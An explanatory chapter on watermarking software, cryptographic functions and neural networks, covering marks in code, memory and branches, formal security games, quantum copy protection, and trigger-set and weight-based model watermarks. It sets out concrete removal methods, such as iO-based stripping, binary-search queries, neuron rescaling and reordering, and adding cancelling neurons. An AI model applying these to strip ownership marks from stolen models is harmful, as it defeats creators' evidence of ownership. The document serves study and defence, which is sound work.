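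Suegami works on Machina iO, a project to make iO practical. The roadmap in *Machina iO*, by the Ethereum research group PSE, lists the project as 10% complete. It scheduled the first obfuscation of a program with at least 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026 and described this as the first practical iO beyond the scale of a lookup table. That schedule is hard to reconcile with the June estimates unless the researchers also find a far faster way to decrypt.

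## Software watermarks: embedding, reading and removing them

Bob can sell exact copies of the trial program without understanding or changing it, so obfuscation and tamper-proofing don't stop him. Alice can instead watermark the program with an ownership mark, which identifies her and is the same in every copy, or with copy-specific marks. Researchers often call copy-specific marks "fingerprints", although in work on neural networks that word usually means a trait the network already has. In software, such a trait is called a birthmark.

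Collberg and Thomborson (1999), in *Software Watermarking*, describe a court case that depended on something like a birthmark. IBM sued people who had copied the built-in software of its PC-AT computer, and argued that the order in which the code saved and restored the processor's registers was a signature. Five registers can be saved in 120 orders. If most of them work equally well, two programmers are unlikely to make the same choice repeatedly by chance. A birthmark can't reveal who leaked a copy, though, because every copy has the same one.

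### What a mark has to withstand

Software watermarking needs one tool that embeds a number in the program and another that reads it back, usually with a secret key. The data rate is the number of hidden bits for each byte the mark adds. Collberg and Thomborson suggest that 64 bits are enough for a copy-specific mark, with 32 for the customer and 16 each for the vendor and the product. The mark should barely slow the program or increase its file size. The reading tool should almost never find a mark in a program that has none, so that a match is good evidence that the program was marked.

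Stealth has two meanings in Collberg, Thomborson and Townsend's *Dynamic Graph-Based Software Fingerprinting*. Bob may be unable to tell whether a program contains a mark at all, or he may know that it does but be unable to find it. Resilience is the mark's ability to survive Bob's attacks, of which there are four main types:

- In an additive attack, he inserts a mark of his own, which may overwrite Alice's or raise doubts about whose came first.
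- In a subtractive attack, he finds the mark and cuts it out.
- In a distortive attack, he runs the whole program through an optimiser or obfuscator and hopes that this damages the mark, wherever it is.
- In a collusive attack, he compares several customers' copies, since the places where they differ may contain the marks.

The requirements conflict. If Alice embeds the same mark ten times, Bob has to destroy all ten, but the marks take up ten times the space and he has ten chances to notice one.

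### Marks in the program file

A static mark is stored in the program file, and Alice can read it without running the program. The simplest is a copyright notice, which Bob can find with a text search. A less obvious method is to reorder parts of the program whose order doesn't affect what it does. Suppose a piece of code handles three cases, numbered 1, 5 and 9. Alice lists the six possible orders, starting with 1-5-9, 1-9-5 and 5-1-9, and gives customer 3 a copy that uses the third. With m cases there are m! orders, which can hold log₂(m!) bits, so 21 cases are enough for a 64-bit mark.

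Davidson and Myhrvold's method, which Microsoft patented in 1996, does this with basic blocks, stretches of code that always run from beginning to end. It rearranges the blocks in the file and adds jumps so that they still run in the original sequence. Bob can destroy the mark by shuffling the blocks again, without knowing its contents. An optimiser that moves related blocks closer together can destroy it by accident.

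Qu and Potkonjak hide the mark in the compiler's choice of registers. A compiler can treat this choice as a graph-colouring problem, in which each variable is a point and each register is a colour. A line joins any two variables that the program needs at the same time, and joined points must have different colours. Suppose the program never needs x and y at the same time, so the compiler would normally put both in register 1. If Alice adds a line between them, the compiler has to use another register for y. Her choice of extra lines encodes the number. According to *Dynamic Graph-Based Software Watermarking* (Collberg, Thomborson and Townsend, 2004), such marks hold few bits and usually don't survive if Bob decompiles the program and compiles it again, because the compiler then chooses the registers again.

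Venkatesan, Vazirani and Sinha instead add new code and encode the number in the graph of possible jumps between its blocks. Code with few connections to the rest of the program would be easy to spot, so they connect it with extra branches guarded by opaque predicates. Small labels on the new blocks let Alice's tool recognise them. *Encoding Watermark Numbers as Cographs* notes that the original paper left open how to turn a number into a graph. SandMark, a research tool for Java programs by Collberg's group at the University of Arizona, filled this gap with graphs that resemble real code, in which each block has at most two exits. But flattening would send every block back to one central switch, erasing the jumps that encode the number.

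### How well opaque predicates carry a mark

Geneviève Arboit proposed splitting the watermark number into pieces and, for each piece, adding an opaque predicate to an existing branch. The predicate is always true, so it doesn't affect the branch, but its constants encode part of the number. Myles and Collberg, in *Software Watermarking via Opaque Predicates*, built this in SandMark and ran each of 30 obfuscations on 11 marked programs. The mark survived 24 of the obfuscations in all 11 programs, and two removed it from every program.

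A second version, with each predicate in its own routine, did worse than the first, though Arboit had expected it to be more secure. It survived 19 obfuscations in every program, and six removed it from every program. SandMark could merge routines or change how the program calls them, which Arboit had thought would be difficult.

Myles and Collberg also tried additive attacks. Adding marks by nine other methods left Arboit's readable, but adding a second mark of either Arboit type destroyed the first, and the second was often unreadable too. An attacker who knows the method can also add an opaque predicate to every condition in the program, so that Alice can't use her tool to identify hers. This slowed a benchmark by 97.5%, so Bob might prefer to add fewer and risk leaving the mark intact.

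In another version, the tool ran the program on a secret input and looked for predicates only at the branches the program reached. The mark survived almost the same set of obfuscations as before. Reading a mark from a running program doesn't help much if the mark is still a recognisable piece of code.

### A list that appears only on a secret input

Collberg and Thomborson's watermark is a data structure that the program builds while it runs. It produces no visible output, unlike Easter eggs, an older kind of dynamic mark. For example, typing *about:mozilla* into the Netscape browser made a fire-breathing creature appear, and an attacker who saw it could use a debugger to find the code that displayed it.

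Alice starts with two secret prime numbers and multiplies them. In the published example, 61 × 73 = 4453. She then writes the product in base 6:

4453 = 3·6⁴ + 2·6³ + 3·6² + 4·6 + 1.

The digits are 3, 2, 3, 4 and 1. Alice adds code that responds to the secret input by creating five objects in memory and linking them in a circle. Each object holds two pointers, which are memory addresses. One pointer leads to the next object in the circle, and the other encodes a digit. An empty pointer means 0, a pointer to the object itself means 1, a pointer to the next object means 2, and so on around the circle.

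| Object | Second pointer leads to | Digit | Place value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, two ahead | 3 | 1,296 | 3,888 |
| B | C, one ahead | 2 | 216 | 432 |
| C | E, two ahead | 3 | 36 | 108 |
| D | B, three ahead | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| E | E, itself | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To read the mark, Alice runs the program under a debugger, enters the secret input and searches memory for the list. SandMark checks the newest objects first, because the program finishes the list just as the secret input ends. It then adds up the contributions and gets 4453.

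The factors are Alice's evidence. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor the product of two very large primes, so someone who can name the factors almost certainly chose the number. The example number, 4453, is far too small, since anyone can factor it by hand in a few minutes, but a list of 255 objects can hold a number of 2,040 bits, or about 614 decimal digits. To mark each customer's copy differently, Alice could choose different primes for each customer and keep a private record of them.

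The mark resists distortion because pointers are hard for optimisers and obfuscators to analyse. These tools often can't determine whether two pointers lead to the same object, so they can't safely rearrange the links. The code that builds the list is also fairly inconspicuous, since many Java programs constantly create and link objects.

*Experience with Software Watermarking* (Palsberg, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2000) describes the first working version, in which every run of the program builds the structure that holds the mark. Alice therefore needs no secret input to read the mark, but Bob can also look for it in any run.

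### Testing the list

In their 2004 tests, Collberg and colleagues attacked the mark with SandMark's obfuscators, about 40 in all, and only one stopped them from reading it. It splits each object into two parts joined by an extra pointer, which changes the distances around the circle. Bob doesn't know which objects belong to the mark, so he has to split objects throughout the program. Doing this twice slowed one test program by 16% and another by 286%, so whether the slowdown is acceptable depends on the program.

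Alice can protect the mark by replacing each object with a ring of three and each link with a path of three. Her tool shrinks the rings and paths back to single objects and links before it reads the number, and it ignores any extra parts Bob has added. The protected mark needs about nine times as much memory for each hidden bit and seven times as much code. A plain 64-bit mark uses only about 285 bytes of memory, so the increase may still be acceptable.

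The evidence for stealth is weaker. Collberg and colleagues collected 622 Java programs from the web and compared their short instruction sequences with those in the code for a 32-bit mark. They counted the mark as stealthy in 395 programs, where fewer than 10% of its sequences were new to the program. The test assumed an attacker who knew only which short sequences occur in the mark, not how often, and who didn't run the program. Someone using a debugger would learn much more than that.

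### Marks in branch decisions

In *Dynamic Path-Based Software Watermarking*, Collberg, Carter and colleagues store the watermark number in the branches a program takes. In their simplest example, the program runs eight pointless tests when given the secret input. Each test that succeeds stands for 0 and each that fails stands for 1, giving 01010110. An attacker could spoil this mark by reversing some of the tests and swapping the branches they lead to.

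The Java version therefore records a 0 each time a branch goes the same way as it did the first time, and a 1 otherwise. If a branch inside a loop leads to blocks A, B, A, B and B in turn, the record is 01011. Reversing the test and swapping the outcomes doesn't change the record, because the program still visits the same blocks in the same order.

Bob can also add his own branches, which insert stray bits into the record. Alice prepares for this by splitting the number into overlapping pieces. If the number is 17, for example, she stores its remainders after division by 6, 10 and 15, which are 5, 7 and 2. Any two remainders are enough to recover 17 if she knows the number is below 30. If Bob's changes turn the last remainder into 1, it is inconsistent with both others, so the tool discards it.

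This redundancy does not make the Java mark secure. Collberg's slides, *Software Watermarking*, report that an attacker has to double the number of branches to destroy a 256-bit mark in 100 pieces, which slows a benchmark by about 40%. But the paper estimates that destroying a mark with acceptable overhead would slow the program by only 10–20%, and concludes that the attack would probably work. More pieces would make the mark harder to destroy, but many pieces slowed a small benchmark, where most of the code runs often, by more than half. In a larger program, the tool could place them in rarely used code, and the slowdown was negligible.

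For ordinary machine code, Collberg and colleagues used a different method, in which changing the code can break the program. They replace a jump with a chain of calls to a special routine, which looks up where to go next from the address that called it. Each jump forward in the file encodes a 1 in the watermark and each jump backward a 0, so forward, backward, forward, forward gives 1011. If Bob inserts anything that shifts the code, the addresses no longer match the routine's table and the program goes wrong. The routine also calculates addresses that other parts of the program need, so he can't simply bypass it.

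The researchers marked eight standard benchmark programs this way. A 512-bit mark made them 12.7% larger and 3.8% slower on average, though two slowed by 15–18%. Adding a single instruction that does nothing broke all eight programs, as did reversing branches or adding a second mark. However, the tests covered only simple automatic changes. Alice's tool finds the special routine by recording a run and looking for calls that don't return to where they came from. Bob could find it the same way and then repair the affected jumps one by one.

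*Threading Software Watermarks*, by Nagra and Thomborson, describes another method. A program can have several threads, which are parts that run side by side, and the method encodes bits in the choice of which thread executes each block of code. Nagra and Thomborson report only a modest effect on speed, but Collberg warns in his slides that the slowdown can be huge.

### Comparing copies and taking parts

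If each copy carries a different mark, Bob can buy two copies and compare them to find the marks. Collberg's defence is to obfuscate each copy differently, so that the files differ almost everywhere and the marks don't stand out. This defence isn't available for pictures or films, because their copies all have to look the same.

Obfuscating each copy of a program differently doesn't hide what the copies do when they run. Collberg and colleagues describe an attacker who runs two copies on the same input and pauses them each time they call the operating system. At each pause, both copies should have built the same structures in memory. A linked structure found in only one copy is probably part of a watermark, and the attacker can trace it back to the code that built it. Collberg and colleagues consider this a very serious threat and suggest filling memory with decoy structures. They admit that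 adding these automatically is difficult, because the decoys have to last long enough to be convincing without using too much memory.

Bob may also take only one valuable module. If he leaves out the code that builds the list, his copy won't contain the mark. Alice could repeat a static mark in every module, but static marks are easier to distort.

### Using a mark as evidence

Suppose Alice finds a pirated copy and reads Bob's customer number in it. This is good evidence that the pirated copy came from Bob's, though someone may have stolen his. She also has to convince a court that her tool really found the number.

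Collberg and colleagues expect the court to call an expert witness. Each side would hand over its tools for embedding and reading marks, explain how they work and justify its choice of key. The expert could then expose a tool that reports Bob's name for every program. Complicated reading rules should also arouse suspicion, because someone with enough freedom to choose the rules can find almost any number in almost any program. A mark is more convincing if it is the product of two large primes and is read by a simple published rule.

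Being able to read a watermark makes it easier to remove, so Thomborson (2000) asked whether an owner could release a reading tool to the public without endangering the marks. He also asked whether a tool that revealed only part of a mark could leave the rest secure, and listed both questions as open problems.

The hardest dispute arises when Bob adds his own mark to a copy that already contains Alice's. Both marks are genuine and can be read, and the file may not show which came first. Alice can produce an earlier version that contains only her mark, but Bob may respond with a key he made up afterwards that appears to find his mark in that version too.

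Alice therefore needs a dated record from before the first sale. She could hash the marked program together with her key, her reading tool and a long random number, and deposit the hash with a notary. The hash doesn't reveal the key, and she can later produce the files and show that they match the hash. Bob can register his own mark only after he obtains the program, so his record will have a later date.

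If Bob sells exact copies, the dated record may be enough to settle who owned the program without a mark. An ownership mark is more useful when he has changed the program so much that he can deny copying it, provided the mark survives the changes.

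## What can be proved about watermarking and copying

Collberg and colleagues' hidden list survived all but one of about 40 obfuscators, but that result doesn't cover obfuscators nobody has written yet. A proof has to cover every attack Bob could try, so cryptographers describe watermarking as a game with exact rules.

### The watermarking game

A watermarking scheme consists of two algorithms. Mark takes a program, a secret key and a message, such as a customer number, and produces a marked program. Extract takes the key and any program, and returns either a message or the answer "unmarked". The game has three steps:

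1. Alice picks a random key and marks her program with a message m.
2. Bob gets the marked program and does whatever he likes with it in polynomial time. He then hands in a program of his own.
3. Bob wins if his program still works and Extract doesn't return m.

The scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of the 2001 work on virtual black-box obfuscation, adds a condition called meaningfulness. Meaningfulness requires Extract to return "unmarked" for practically every program that Alice never marked.

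The rules also have to define "still works". Under a strict definition, Bob's program must give the same output as Alice's for every input. Under a looser one, the outputs need to match on only a fraction ε of the inputs. If ε is 1%, Bob's program can get 99% of the outputs wrong, so a scheme that withstands him under this rule is much stronger. The rules can also let Bob see marks on other programs, or ask whether a program of his contains a mark. Letting him ask is realistic, because Alice has to use Extract on suspicious programs and Bob may learn the results.

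Hopper, Molnar and Wagner (2006), in *From Weak to Strong Watermarking*, found shortcomings in earlier definitions of watermarking and proposed a stricter one that covers digital objects, including pictures and videos. They also proposed two weaker conditions that seemed closer to what practical designers wanted, and showed how to turn a scheme that meets them into one that meets the strict definition. A designer can therefore aim for the weaker conditions first, but must still find a scheme that meets them.

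### Removing a mark with iO

The designers of the marks in the previous section tried to leave the program's outputs unchanged. Barak and colleagues proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists, Bob can remove any mark of this kind by running iO on his copy. The proof compares two programs:

1. Let M be the marked program. Let U be the original, padded with useless instructions until it is as long as M. The two programs have the same size and compute the same function.
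2. No efficient test can therefore tell iO(M) from iO(U).
3. Alice never marked iO(U), so Extract almost always answers "unmarked" for it.
4. Extract is an efficient test too. If it found the mark in iO(M) even 1% of the time, it would tell the two apart. It therefore almost never finds the mark.

Bob doesn't need to find the mark, know how it works, or have U, which appears only in the proof. The argument also covers the list that appears in memory on a secret input, because Extract still counts as a test if it runs the program under a debugger.

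This attack is theoretical for now, since the iO designs described earlier would take trillions of years to run a program once. But it limits what Alice can hope to prove. iO exists if four well-studied problems are hard, so a proof that some output-preserving mark resists every attack would also prove that at least one of those problems is not hard.

Barak and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't need iO. They construct programs whose original source code Bob can rebuild from any working copy. The rebuilt code has no watermark, so no watermarking scheme can protect every program.

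### Marks that change a hidden answer

The iO attack works only if the marked and unmarked programs compute the same function. Barak and colleagues suggested that Alice could instead change the answer for one random input and use an obfuscator to hide the change. *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2016) used changes of this kind to build a provably secure scheme.

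Their scheme marks pseudorandom functions (PRFs), whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. A film player might use one to turn each scene's number into the key that decrypts it. If inputs are 128 bits long and Alice changes a single answer, a customer has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of noticing on any random input. Running iO on the marked program no longer helps Bob, because iO preserves every answer, including the changed one.

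The theorem has the following conditions:

- iO exists, and the PRF is puncturable. This means that Alice can make a restricted key that works for every input except a chosen one, where the correct output still looks random to whoever holds the restricted key.
- The marked program may give wrong answers, but only on a negligible fraction of inputs.
- Marking requires a secret key, but anyone can read marks.
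- Bob may request marked versions of other programs.
- Bob's program must still be correct on a certain fraction of inputs. If Extract only has to tell marked programs from unmarked ones, this fraction can be small. If it has to recover a message, the fraction must be more than half.

A simple attack explains the threshold of one half. Suppose Bob has two different functions, one marked with customer number 3 and the other with 4. He writes a program that uses the first function for even inputs and the second for odd ones. This program agrees with each function on half of its inputs, so a threshold of exactly one half would require Extract to return both numbers.

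In 2000, Thomborson asked whether an owner could publish a tool for reading watermarks without endangering them. An owner can do so for pseudorandom functions (PRFs) if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. According to Quach, Wichs and Zirdelis in *Watermarking PRFs under Standard Assumptions*, earlier schemes for cryptographic functions were secure only against attackers who could change the program in limited ways, and an attacker could remove the marks by obfuscating the program.

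### Marking without iO

*Watermarking Cryptographic Functionalities from Standard Lattice Assumptions* (Kim and Wu, 2017) replaced iO with learning with errors, one of the problems discussed earlier. Only a watermarking authority can add or read marks in this scheme. A serious weakness is that Bob can remove a mark if he can ask the authority whether programs of his choice are marked.

He does this with a binary search, which Cohen and colleagues had already described. In a simplified version, a function has eight inputs, 0 to 7, and the answer for 5 has been changed. Bob alters the answers for 0 to 3 and asks whether the program is still marked. It is, so the hidden input must be one of the other four. He restores those answers, alters the ones for 4 and 5, and the mark disappears. He then alters only the answer for 4, and the mark is back. After three questions, he knows the hidden input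 is 5 and can change its answer. With 128-bit inputs he would need about 128 questions.

In 2018, Quach and colleagues found a design in which Bob gains little from such questions. Let f be a puncturable PRF, z a secret random input and E encryption with the authority's public key. A simplified version of their function is

F(x) = (f(x), E(f(z), z)).

The second part of the output never changes, and it contains the secret input z and its correct answer f(z) in encrypted form. To mark the function, Alice punctures f at z, so the program gives a wrong answer there. To read the mark, the authority runs a suspicious program on random inputs and decrypts the second part of the output to learn z and f(z). It then runs the program on z and compares the result with f(z).

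Suppose z is 7 and f(7) is 42, but the marked program returns 13. To remove the mark, Bob has to make his program return 42. He has a punctured key that doesn't reveal 42 and a ciphertext he can't read. Each question to the authority tests only one guess, and real outputs have far too many possible values to guess. If he drops the ciphertext instead, his program no longer computes F.

This F isn't yet pseudorandom, since half of every output is the same, so the full design adds a second layer of encryption that changes with x. Anyone can mark a function, and the basic version can rely on the difficulty of factoring instead of lattices. The drawback is that the authority can use its key to distinguish the outputs of any function in the family, marked or not, from random numbers. Quach and colleagues consider this acceptable because users have to trust the authority anyway. Kim and Wu disagree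 in their later *Watermarking PRFs from Lattices*, pointing out that the authority needs only two outputs to do this and could spy on users who had never dealt with it.

In Kim and Wu's later scheme, the authority holds a trapdoor that lets it recover a function's key from any program that computes the function closely enough. It uses the key to find the hidden inputs, then checks the program's outputs on them. The function's outputs still look random to the authority unless a user happens to evaluate the function on rare, special inputs.

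The same paper deals with forged marks. If a wrong answer at one hidden input counted as a mark, someone who corrupted a random thousandth of a function's answers would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of forging a mark. Kim and Wu use many hidden inputs and require a wrong answer at every one. With 128 inputs, the forger's chance falls to 1 in 10³⁸⁴.

The table compares the versions that can embed a message.

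| Scheme | Who can mark | Who can read marks | Secure if Bob can ask about marks | Can the authority recognise an unmarked function's outputs? | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Authority | Anyone | Yes | No | iO |
| Kim and Wu, 2017 | Authority | Authority | No | No | Learning with errors |
| Quach and colleagues | Anyone | Authority | Yes | Yes | Learning with errors |
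| Kim and Wu, later scheme | Authority | Authority | Yes | Only on rare inputs | Learning with errors |

None of the lattice schemes lets the public read marks. Kim and Wu describe that goal, under standard assumptions, as a major open problem.

### A useful program that doesn't count as working

All these proofs depend on the definition of "still works", and *Beyond Software Watermarking* (Goyal, Kim and colleagues, 2021) identified a major flaw in it. The definition protects Alice only against programs that return complete, correct outputs. Suppose a film player decrypts each 128-bit block by combining it with a PRF output using exclusive or, and Bob writes a program that returns only the first 32 bits of each PRF output. His program still decrypts a quarter of every block, but because it never returns a complete output, it counts as broken and Extract is allowed to miss the mark.

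Goyal and colleagues instead require the mark to survive in any program that can tell the function's outputs from random numbers. Bob's 32-bit program can easily do that, so it would have to contain the mark. They call functions with this property traceable PRFs, after traitor tracing, a type of encryption that lets a seller who finds a pirate decoder work out whose key was used to make it. They built a version from standard lattice assumptions that is secure if the attacker has only one marked key. A version that stays secure when any number of customers pool their keys requires iO.

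This is a better match for what a seller wants, because a pirate only needs a product that people will use, even if it is much worse than the original. It also shows that a security proof can leave out a lot when its definition is too narrow. The earlier theorems were correct, but Bob could ignore the mark without contradicting any of them.

### Functions that Bob can learn

Changing a hidden answer doesn't help if Bob can learn the function from the program's answers. Suppose a program computes ax + b modulo a large prime, and Bob knows this but not a and b. He runs it on 0 and gets 5, then on 1 and gets 8, so b is 5 and a is 3. He then writes a new program for 3x + 5 that contains none of Alice's code. If Alice had changed one answer among 2¹²⁸, his two inputs would almost certainly have missed it, and his program would give the correct answer there.

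Barak and colleagues noted this problem for functions that an attacker can learn exactly. Cohen and colleagues extended it to schemes that allow the marked program to make rare mistakes. The licence check is learnable because Bob can try all 365 dates and write his own version. Distillation does the same approximately for a neural network by training a new network on the old one's answers.

PRFs are at the other extreme, since their outputs look random however many of them Bob has seen. Most commercial software lies in between. No one knows how to reconstruct a word processor from its responses or has proved that it can't be done. Quach and colleagues therefore restrict their work to cryptographic programs and give tax software as an example of what falls outside it. *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (2024) likewise finds that provable schemes seem limited to cryptographic tasks such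 as evaluating PRFs, signing and decrypting. For other programs, Alice still has to rely on the kinds of marks that Collberg and others tested, without a proof that they will survive.

### Copying and quantum states

Even a perfect watermark doesn't stop Bob from copying the program along with its mark. An ordinary program is a string of bits, so an exact copy runs as well as the original on the same kind of machine. No cryptographic assumption changes this. To stop copying, Alice has to make the program depend on something Bob can't duplicate, such as a secret inside a chip or a server she controls. Quantum physics offers another possibility.

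A quantum bit, or qubit, has two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, but it can also be in a combination of them. Suppose a machine could copy both basic states, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so the machine would act on an equal combination as follows:

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 → (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.

Two real copies of the combination would be

(|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2.

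Measuring the machine's two qubits always gives matching results, but two real copies would differ half the time. So the machine has not copied the state, and the same argument rules out any machine that copies every unknown state.

In 2009, Scott Aaronson proposed that Alice could protect her software by encoding it in a quantum state that Bob can run but not duplicate. Bob has to measure the state to get the program's output, and measurement usually disturbs a quantum state. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (Çakan and Goyal, 2025) quotes a lemma that limits this disturbance. If a measurement gives a particular result with probability 1 − ε, Bob can note the result and then undo the calculation, and the state will have changed by at most √ε in a standard measure of distance. If the program errs once in a trillion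 runs, each run changes the state by at most one millionth on that measure.

Bob only needs a second program that works, not an exact copy of the state, so cryptographers again define security with a game. Bob gets one quantum program and divides whatever he makes from it between two partners, who may not communicate afterwards. Each partner receives a random input, and Bob wins if both give the correct answer. For a function with a one-bit output, he can win half the time by giving the program to one partner and letting the other guess. *Classical Oracle Separation of QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy and Quantum Cryptography* (2026) therefore calls a PRF copy-protected if no efficient quantum attacker can win with probability noticeably above ½.

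Learnable functions can't be copy-protected either, because Bob could learn the function and write his own program for the second partner to run. But copy protection is possible in theory for many cryptographic functions. Çakan and Goyal proved that it exists for any scheme in which Alice can make a restricted program that handles unrelated inputs but doesn't help with a chosen input or those related to it. The chosen input has to be hard enough to predict. The proof assumes one-way functions and iO with subexponential security.

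Work in 2026 relaxed other parts of the game. Customers with several copies could pool them, so *More is Less* (2026) requires that an attacker with k copies can't make k + 1 working programs. Its construction covers unlearnable functions but uses an oracle, an idealised operation available to every party. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) deals with cases where the two partners receive related inputs, as they might if both want to watch the same film. The paper on QMA and QCMA also uses an oracle, and considers copy protection in a world where P equals QCMA, a quantum relative of NP, and most conventional cryptography would fail.

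Secure leasing is a less demanding goal than copy protection. Bob can return or delete a quantum key and prove that he can no longer use it. *Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* (2026) covers both goals for trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (2025) builds leasing schemes from watermarkable encryption, signatures and unpredictable functions. The party who leases out the key needs only an ordinary computer, and the watermarkable encryption requires only ordinary public-key encryption.

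These results are theoretical. Bob would need a quantum computer to run such a program and a quantum memory to keep it between runs. Çakan and Goyal's theorem also requires an iO that quantum computers can't break, and nobody has yet built one from standard assumptions. Even then, the protection would cover only the program. Bob could still freely copy a film that the program decrypts, because the decrypted film is ordinary data.

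## Watermarks and fingerprints in neural networks

Alice's product may be a trained neural network instead of a program. Bob then has the weights, and he can copy them, fine-tune them or sell access to the network under another name. A model watermark is a mark Alice deliberately puts into the network so that she can later recognise it as hers. Marks in generated text or images are instead meant to show which system produced a particular passage or picture.

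The limit on watermarking learnable functions applies to neural networks too, because Bob can distil the network. But distillation takes data and computing time, so a mark is still useful if removing it takes Bob about as much of both as training a network of his own.

### Marks in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described what they believed was the first watermark for a deep network. Alice picks one layer and treats its weights as a list, w. Her secret key X is a table of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit j, she multiplies each weight by the matching number in row j and adds the products:

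bit j = 1 if Σ Xⱼᵢwᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, and the key's rows are (1, −1) and (1, 3). The first sum is 2 + 1 = 3, which gives a 1. The second is 2 − 3 = −1, which gives a 0. The weights therefore encode the bits 1 and 0.

Alice embeds the message during training, which normally adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. She adds a penalty that grows when a sum has the wrong sign. A large network has many sets of weights that work about equally well, so the penalty can guide training to one that also encodes her message. Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a small image classifier, whose error rate was 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without it. When they instead altered the weights of an already trained network until every bit was correct, the error rate rose to 10.57%.

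The mark survived ordinary changes well. Fine-tuning caused no bit errors, even when the new task used different pictures. Setting the smallest 65% of the layer's weights to zero also caused none, and zeroing 80% caused two. Adding a second 256-bit mark to the same layer flipped 30.9% of the original mark's bits in the smallest layer tested and 0.4% in the largest.

This is the counterpart of a static software watermark, because Alice reads it from the file without running anything. Like Qu and Potkonjak's mark in the choice of registers, it uses a choice that hardly affects the result. Alice can also make it copy-specific by fine-tuning a different message into each customer's copy. Two customers could respond by averaging their weights, and the averaged model would usually still work because their copies differ only by a little fine-tuning. The sums average too, so a 3 in one copy and a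 −2 in the other become 0.5, and the second customer's bit is lost.

### Marks in behaviour

Alice needs Bob's file to read a mark in the weights, and he won't give it to her if he only sells access to the network. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) puts the mark in the network's answers instead. Alice chooses a secret set of inputs, called a trigger set, gives each one a wrong label and trains the network to return those labels. Attackers can use the same technique, known as a backdoor, to do harm.

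If the network sorts pictures into ten classes and Alice's trigger set is 20 abstract patterns with randomly chosen labels, an unmarked network would match all 20 labels with a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. This assumes, as Adi and colleagues do, that a network's output for a meaningless input is random. Alice can therefore test Bob's service by sending it her patterns.

A trigger set is a dynamic mark, much like an Easter egg in software. Some other schemes read the network's internal values while it processes chosen inputs. These schemes are closer to Collberg and Thomborson's hidden list, which appears only in memory.

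Alice also has to show that she chose the trigger set before she saw Bob's network. Adi and colleagues use commitments for this, which work much like the hash that Alice deposited with a notary. They also define a publicly verifiable scheme, in which Alice convinces a verifier without revealing her secret key.

Under one definition, a watermark counts as persistent even if a thief can remove it and keep the network accurate, provided he could have made any other network equally accurate in the same time. The stolen weights would then have saved him no time.

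In practice, removal has often taken much less effort than that. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, tested published watermarks for image classifiers against a wide range of removal attacks and found that none of them was robust. Most such attacks retrain or alter the network, which requires some data or reduces accuracy. Marks in the weights have a further weakness that Bob can exploit without data or any loss of accuracy.

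### Different weights, same network

Many networks use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a network with one input x and two such neurons:

y = 3·ReLU(2x) + 4·ReLU(−x).

The incoming weights are 2 and −1, the same pair that encoded 10 above, and the outgoing weights are 3 and 4. The network gives 30 for x = 5 and 20 for x = −5.

Bob multiplies the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so the two changes cancel. He then swaps the neurons:

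y = 4·ReLU(−x) + 0.3·ReLU(20x).

The outputs are still 30 and 20, and every other input gives the same answer as before. But the incoming weights are now −1 and 20. With Alice's key, the first sum is −1 − 20 = −21 and the second is −1 + 60 = 59, so she reads 01. Both bits are wrong, although Bob used no training data and knew nothing about the key.

A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, and Bob can also choose a different c for each neuron. Uchida and colleagues partly anticipated the reordering. They averaged the weights over the marked layer's filters (a convolutional layer's equivalent of neurons), so the order of those filters doesn't matter. But reordering the filters in the previous layer still rearranges the averaged weights.

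Davidson and Myhrvold's software mark is also vulnerable to reordering. Trigger sets survive reordering because it leaves the network's answers unchanged, including its wrong answers to the trigger inputs.

Alice can try to restore the neurons' original order. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) gives each neuron a code based on its outputs for chosen inputs. Those outputs stay the same when Bob reorders earlier layers. She can also choose a mark that these changes don't affect. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) stores the message in certain frequency components of a network's filters, and proves that the mark withstands fine-tuning, rescaling and reordering. In tests on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, reordering never prevented detection. But Bob can also change the number of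 neurons.

### Neurons that do nothing

Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, added neurons that don't affect the output. The two-neuron network illustrates their three methods.

| Version | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 | 3, 4 |
| With an idle neuron | 2, −1, 7 | 3, 4, 0 |
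| With a cancelling pair | 2, −1, 7, 7 | 3, 4, 5, −5 |
| With the first neuron split | 2, 2, −1 | 1, 2, 4 |

All four versions compute the same function. An idle neuron is easy to spot because of its zero, so Yan and colleagues preferred the other two methods. They then rescaled and shuffled the neurons to hide the additions. They compare this to program obfuscation, except that here the attacker does the obfuscating.

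They attacked nine published schemes in which Alice reads the watermark from inside the network. Most of the reading tools failed to run because the added neurons had changed the layer's size. To get the tools to run, the researchers added a step that deleted the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer fitted. The recovered messages were still close to random, and in most cases adding fewer than 5% more neurons was enough to cause this. The networks performed exactly as well as before. A defender could remove the extra neurons, but could recover the mark only by comparing the network with the original watermarked one.

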